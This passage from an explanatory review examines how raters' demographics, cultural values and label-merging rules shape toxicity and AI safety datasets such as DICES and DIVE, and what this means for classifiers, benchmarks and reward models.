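Their significance test is also too lenient. It compares a group's value with the average of 100 random splits, which varies far less than any single split, so ordinary chance variation can look significant. They estimate that reliable results need up to 20 raters per comment, about four times as many as Kumar and colleagues used.

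### Predicting one person's rating

Even if LGBTQ+ raters are stricter on average, knowing that someone is LGBTQ+ may not help predict that person's ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 5,002 of Kumar's raters. They trained a model with a separate component for each rater, then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The model predicted ratings no better with the real groups than with the random ones. For women's ratings, for example, it scored 62.3 out of 100 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

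The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. But the test also made it hard to show that identity helps predict ratings, because the model had already trained on about 17 ratings from each person, which indicate how strict someone is far more directly than age or gender does.

Even without such a record, a real group difference can fail to improve a guess about one person's rating. Suppose a rater who isn't LGBTQ+ has a 30% chance of calling a certain comment toxic. Kumar's odds ratio of 1.64 implies a 41% chance for an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater. That 11-percentage-point difference is substantial, but the best guess for both raters is still "not toxic", so knowing that someone is LGBTQ+ doesn't make the guess more accurate.

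With an odds ratio of 1.64, identity changes the best guess only when the first rater's chance of rating a comment toxic is between about 38% and 50%. If that chance is 45%, for example, the LGBTQ+ rater's is 57%, so the best guess for the LGBTQ+ rater becomes "toxic". Identity should therefore help predict ratings mainly on comments that already divide people fairly evenly.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found something similar in hate speech ratings. They tested models on raters and comments that were both absent from the training data. In four combinations of data and model, adding demographics changed the AUC by between roughly zero and 0.013. The largest gain, from 0.647 to 0.660, came when raters disagreed little about the training comments and a lot about the test comments. With shuffled demographics the AUC was 0.645, so this small gain came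 from real information about the raters.

Some studies report much larger gains. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that Orlikowski and colleagues found no gain because they used one trait at a time and had too few ratings to train a component for each person. Zhang and Çöltekin combined eight traits in Kumar's data and raised the F1 score for individual ratings from 0.543 to 0.645. However, the 0.543 comes from a model with a component for each rater, the design they criticize. When they used a different language model to read the comments, a simple model with no information about raters reached 0.613, which reduces the gain to about three points.

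Their test also used new comments but the same raters, and a combination of eight traits may identify a person almost as well as a name. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Beyond Demographics* how this can mislead. They trained a language model on five datasets covering offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and other judgments. For raters the model had seen before, adding age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID number brought no further gain.

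The traits hardly helped for new raters. Orlikowski and colleagues then compared people whose combination of traits was unique in the data with people who shared a common combination, and found that the improvement came mainly from those with unique combinations. The model had apparently learned to recognize individuals by their traits and learned very little about how groups such as older women rate. Zhang and Çöltekin's results could have the same explanation, and only a test on new raters would rule it out.

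Attitudes may predict ratings better than demographics do, though the evidence is thin. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism labels in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. Sap and colleagues found correlations that suggest the same, but they didn't test whether attitudes predict the ratings that new people give.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026), found that demographic traits explained little of the disagreement between raters. In three datasets, no single trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, compared with overall agreement of 63% to 71%.

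When Wang and colleagues gave language models a rater's demographics, predictions for individuals barely improved and sometimes got worse. Predictions of the average rating in a group or a whole population improved more clearly. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but keeps any shared tendency, so a small group difference becomes easier to see. Part of the improvement may have come from giving the models varied profiles, which made their estimates less extreme. Without demographics, the models too often predicted that almost nobody would object to an item.

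A small tendency shared by the raters in a group can also have a large effect on labels. If 30% of one group and 41% of another would call a comment toxic, a majority of five raters would label it toxic about 16% of the time if all five came from the first group, and about a third of the time if they all came from the second.

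## Safety ratings of AI systems and what a single label loses

In the studies described so far, raters mostly judged what other people had written. Developers of AI systems usually ask raters whether a chatbot's reply or a generated image is safe, a question that covers dangerous advice, bias and false information as well as abuse. The average differences between groups of raters again tend to be small, but some individual items divide the groups sharply.

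### DICES: chatbot conversations

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had raters judge conversations in which people had tried to provoke Google's LaMDA chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. For one set of 990 conversations, they recruited 173 raters in the United States and India and collected 60 to 70 ratings of each conversation. For a second set of 350, they had 123 US raters judge every conversation, then removed those who did careless work, leaving 104 raters. These raters all saw the same conversations, so differences between groups can't come from their having rated different ones.

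In one of the 350 conversations, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 White raters. If those percentages held for other raters, most of a panel of five White raters would call the reply unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for a panel of five Black raters. But Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone could produce such a wide gap on a few of the 350.

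A joint analysis of both sets used a baseline for each rater and each conversation. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. South Asian women were stricter than White raters, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about half those of White men. The data contain only 24 East Asian raters in total, so a few unusual raters could strongly affect the result for East Asian women. The whole model explained 60% of the variation with or without the combinations.

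### How the merging rule changes the verdict

In the DICES set of 350 conversations, raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, Aroyo and colleagues counted that rater's verdict as "unsafe". About a third of the verdicts were unsafe.

This rule can change the label when raters object for different reasons. Suppose 20% of raters object to a reply as biased, another 20% as false and another 20% as dangerous. Under the DICES rule, 60% of the verdicts are "unsafe", so the majority label is "unsafe". If the developer instead took a majority vote on each question, each objection would get only 20%, and the label would be "safe".

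AIhub reports that the raters split almost evenly on about 20% of the 350 conversations. A small change in the rater pool or in how "unsure" answers are handled can reverse the label on those conversations.

Using experts changes the labels even more. Google's trust and safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Switching from the crowd's majority to the expert label therefore raises the share of conversations labeled unsafe by 26 percentage points.

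### DIVE: generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a similar dataset, DIVE, from 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. They recruited equally from 30 groups, combining two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The main results use 31,980 responses from 637 people. Agreement was only 0.24, but Rastogi and colleagues chose the pairs because they had divided earlier raters, so the figure is weak evidence about generated images in general.

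Raters scored how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the probability that a rating from the first group is higher than one from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z and Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

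The differences between generations are statistically significant but too small to matter. The gender and race gaps are modest, and they shrink when raters judge on behalf of other people. If a developer asks "Is this harmful?" without saying to whom, some raters will probably answer for themselves and some for other people.

Black raters, especially younger ones, also agreed with each other more than with other raters. Agreement among Gen Z Black raters was 1.39 times as high as their agreement with everyone else. Rastogi and colleagues tested groups defined by one or two traits. After correction for multiple tests, the results were significant only for Black raters as a whole, Gen Z Black raters and Millennial Black raters.

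Rastogi and colleagues tested which content divides groups by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counting the pairs that only one side would usually flag. Of the 450 pairs in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the others passed. South Asian raters also flagged violent and sexually explicit images that the others passed, and Black raters did the same for violent images. Women flagged 9 to 14 more pairs than men in each category.

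The 100 repetitions make these counts look more reliable than they are. Each pair has only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so every repetition drew five of the same six or so people. The repetitions show that the result doesn't depend on which five the developer hires, but a different group of South Asian raters might flag different images.

### Cultural values

Most raters in these datasets live in a few countries. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that report each rater's demographics and country. They used an existing map of national values, which places countries by how traditional or secular they are and how much they value self-expression over economic and physical security.

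In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped explain ratings even after Saakyan and colleagues accounted for demographics. Adding culture reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average. DIVE was one of the two exceptions, perhaps because all its raters lived in the United States or Britain.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that about 10% of items are considered unsafe by exactly one of four broad cultural groups. The figure was 13% in the larger DICES set, which compares US and Indian raters. They describe the 10% as the rate at which developers would miss unsafe content without diverse raters, but it is a share of all items, not of the unsafe ones. It also falls to about 3% under a stricter cut-off. Some of the 10% is probably chance. Their method would flag an item as culturally divisive about 30% of the time even if exactly half the people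 in each of two groups would call it unsafe.

Hiring raters from the missing culture may not help either, unless the developer also changes the rule for merging ratings. If three cultural groups consider an item safe, a majority vote will usually still label it "safe" after the fourth group is added, as with the invented comment about a minority.

Professional training doesn't remove systematic disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that three psychiatrists using the same rubric disagreed widely about 360 chatbot replies, most of all on suicide and self-harm. The researchers traced this to the psychiatrists' clinical philosophies rather than their demographics.

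### Safety classifiers: false alarms and misses

Wrongly flagging a text as toxic mainly harms its writer, while missing a toxic text mainly harms the person it attacks. Hartmann and colleagues review studies showing that the Perspective classifier made both errors in ways that disadvantaged minorities. It too often flagged African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, and too rarely flagged hate against marginalized groups. When AI developers use such a classifier to filter training data, they also remove some of these communities' harmless writing.

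Researchers have measured these errors but can't say how much Jigsaw's undisclosed raters contributed to them, since the instructions or the choice of training texts could also have caused them. Hiring more Black raters might do little to reduce errors on posts in African American English, because Black and white raters judged such posts similarly in both studies by Sap et al.

Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's ratings with those of two image safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and of earlier raters trained on a safety policy. Both classifiers and the majority of the policy-trained raters rated 68% of the bias pairs safe, compared with 37% of the violent and explicit pairs. All three missed many of the bias cases that DIVE's diverse raters flagged.

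The selection of images exaggerates this result for the policy-trained raters. Rastogi and colleagues gave first priority to pairs that two of five policy-trained raters had called unsafe, so the majority had passed them. The classifiers' misses are better evidence of a blind spot because the classifiers' verdicts played no part in the selection. But DIVE can't show that a different mix of raters would have prevented these misses. The demographics of the policy-trained raters are unknown, and these raters may simply have applied a narrower definition of harm.

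### Benchmark scores

A benchmark gives a model a score, such as the percentage of its outputs that are rated unsafe. DIVE suggests how that score could depend on which group rates the outputs. If a general pool rated all 450 of a model's images safe, but South Asian raters rated 25 of them unsafe, the model's unsafe rate would be 0% for the general pool and almost 6% for the South Asian raters. If the limit were 5%, the model would fail only when South Asian raters judged it.

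That example is an inference from ratings of individual images, since Rastogi and colleagues compared groups of raters, not image models. DICES contains only one chatbot, so it can't show whether different groups would rank models differently. A stricter group would give every model a worse score but might not change which model comes first. The ranking changes only if one group objects to the typical faults of one model and another group objects to those of another.

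Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also trained new systems on its scores, then evaluated those systems with Perspective itself or with benchmarks it had labeled. A model that learned to treat a harmless dialect as toxic could score well because the evaluation contained the same mistake. Hartmann and colleagues document this circular evaluation but don't measure how much it distorted results.

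In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, with a later version of Perspective and got a different ranking. The difference came from a software update, but it shows that models' toxicity scores can be close enough for a modest change in scoring to alter their ranking.

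Many developers now use language models as raters, which raises the question of whose views the models reproduce. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with human raters on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models' estimated probability of agreeing with any demographic group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, and the group they agreed with most changed from one dataset to another. Their agreement with a rater depended far more on how much people disagreed about the item than on the rater's demographic group.

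This is good evidence against a large, consistent bias in those 2024 models. But Brown and colleagues combined all non-white raters into one group and averaged over items. A model could match white raters more closely on comments about race and non-white raters more closely on other items, and still look neutral on average.

Asking a model to imitate a group hasn't worked reliably. Saakyan and colleagues tested four newer or specially trained models. On the dataset with the widest cultural coverage, the models didn't consistently beat a rule that always answers "unsafe". Trained models were better at picking out items that cultures are likely to disagree about, which could help a developer decide where to spend money on human raters.

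### Reward models

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers show people two replies and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*, and then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula has no place for the rater. Suppose 60% of most raters prefer A, but only 10% of a group that makes up 13% of the pool do. The pooled preference for A is then

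0.87 × 0.60 + 0.13 × 0.10 = 0.535,

and A's score comes out 0.14 higher than B's. If the developer trains the chatbot hard enough to maximize this score, it will nearly always give reply A, even though 90% of the group prefers B. In practice developers limit how far this training can move the chatbot, which softens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

The arithmetic is sound, but none of these rating studies measures how large the effect is in real chatbots. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging ratings from experts with incompatible philosophies could produce incoherent replies, but they didn't train a reward model to test this. They also cite a review which found that most major papers on this kind of training don't report how well their raters agreed.

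### Publishing ratings and recruiting by identity

The least drastic remedy is to publish each rater's individual ratings. Anyone can then combine them using a different rule, and much of the evidence in this field comes from reanalyses of Kumar's data or DICES.

The main objection to sharing raters' demographics alongside their ratings is privacy. A rare combination of age, ethnicity and education can identify a person, and raters may not want their opinions on race or religion traced back to them. Homan and colleagues protected four Middle Eastern or North African raters by merging them into a category called "Other", but this also made it impossible to study that group. Saakyan and colleagues add that people may use demographic data to stereotype individuals. These are good reasons to restrict access to detailed demographics, but not to discard the individual ratings.

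A developer can go further by recruiting raters by identity, hiring enough members of a particular group to learn what they think of content about that group. Goyal and colleagues first tested this with their specialized rater pools.

But members of a group disagree among themselves, and someone has to decide which identity is relevant to a post about, for example, a gay Muslim man. Recruiting raters by identity also means asking people to spend hours looking at attacks on their own community. DIVE paid roughly 700 recruits $22.50 each, or about $16 per image, before fees and staff time. That rate is too high for millions of training examples but affordable for a benchmark of a thousand. Identity pools therefore make most sense for tests and for content where there is already evidence of a split.

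### Predicting a spread or a jury

A model can also predict how many raters would object, instead of a single verdict, but like any share this doesn't reveal who objected.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) presents a model that predicts how each rater would judge a text. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example half women and a third Black, and the system returns that jury's predicted verdict. Every majority vote depends on who the raters are, and this approach requires the developer to choose their makeup explicitly.

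Jury learning depends on accurately predicting each person's ratings, and knowing their demographics helps little with that. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tested a version of jury learning on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but did much worse on Kumar's toxicity ratings. Their own model, which routes each prediction through components that can specialize in different groups, performed best on Kumar's data. On DICES, where they found little demographic influence, an ordinary language model performed best.

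As in Zhang and Çöltekin's test, the texts were new but many of the raters weren't. On DICES, 85% of raters appeared in both the training and test data. This overlap is fine for predicting how a jury of known raters would label new texts, but it makes the results much weaker evidence that a simulated panel of Black women represents Black women in general.

### Written policies

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger and colleagues distinguish between asking raters for their own views and asking them to apply a written policy whatever their views. When raters apply a policy, disagreement is a sign that someone made a mistake or that the policy is unclear, and a single label makes sense.

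There are good reasons to label texts according to a single written policy. A filter must either block a text or let it through, and users can reasonably expect the same rule for everybody. They can read a published rule and appeal against a decision, which they can't do when the label is just the average opinion of five raters. Majority opinion is also a poor test of some dangers, because bad medical advice remains dangerous even if most raters see nothing wrong with it. A policy can also protect minorities by requiring raters to allow reclaimed slurs, or to flag a racist claim that many of them agree with.

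But the policy still reflects someone's view. Under the DICES questions, a chatbot can count as unsafe for promoting a brand or engaging with a controversial topic. That looks more like a company's idea of risk than most people's idea of harm. Some newer classifiers let the user supply the policy as a written prompt, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt.

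Raters also have to interpret the guidelines they are given. The policy-trained raters in DIVE's source data had studied safety guidelines but still disagreed about many images. More detailed instructions can reduce such disagreement, but their writers then decide more of the contested cases in advance, usually without asking the people affected.

A developer can use both approaches by collecting personal judgments from a varied pool of raters to write and check the policy, then having trained raters apply it. For the reply about the lynching tree, the personal judgments would show that most Black raters called it unsafe and most White raters didn't. The policy's author would still have to decide whether that is enough reason to block the reply.
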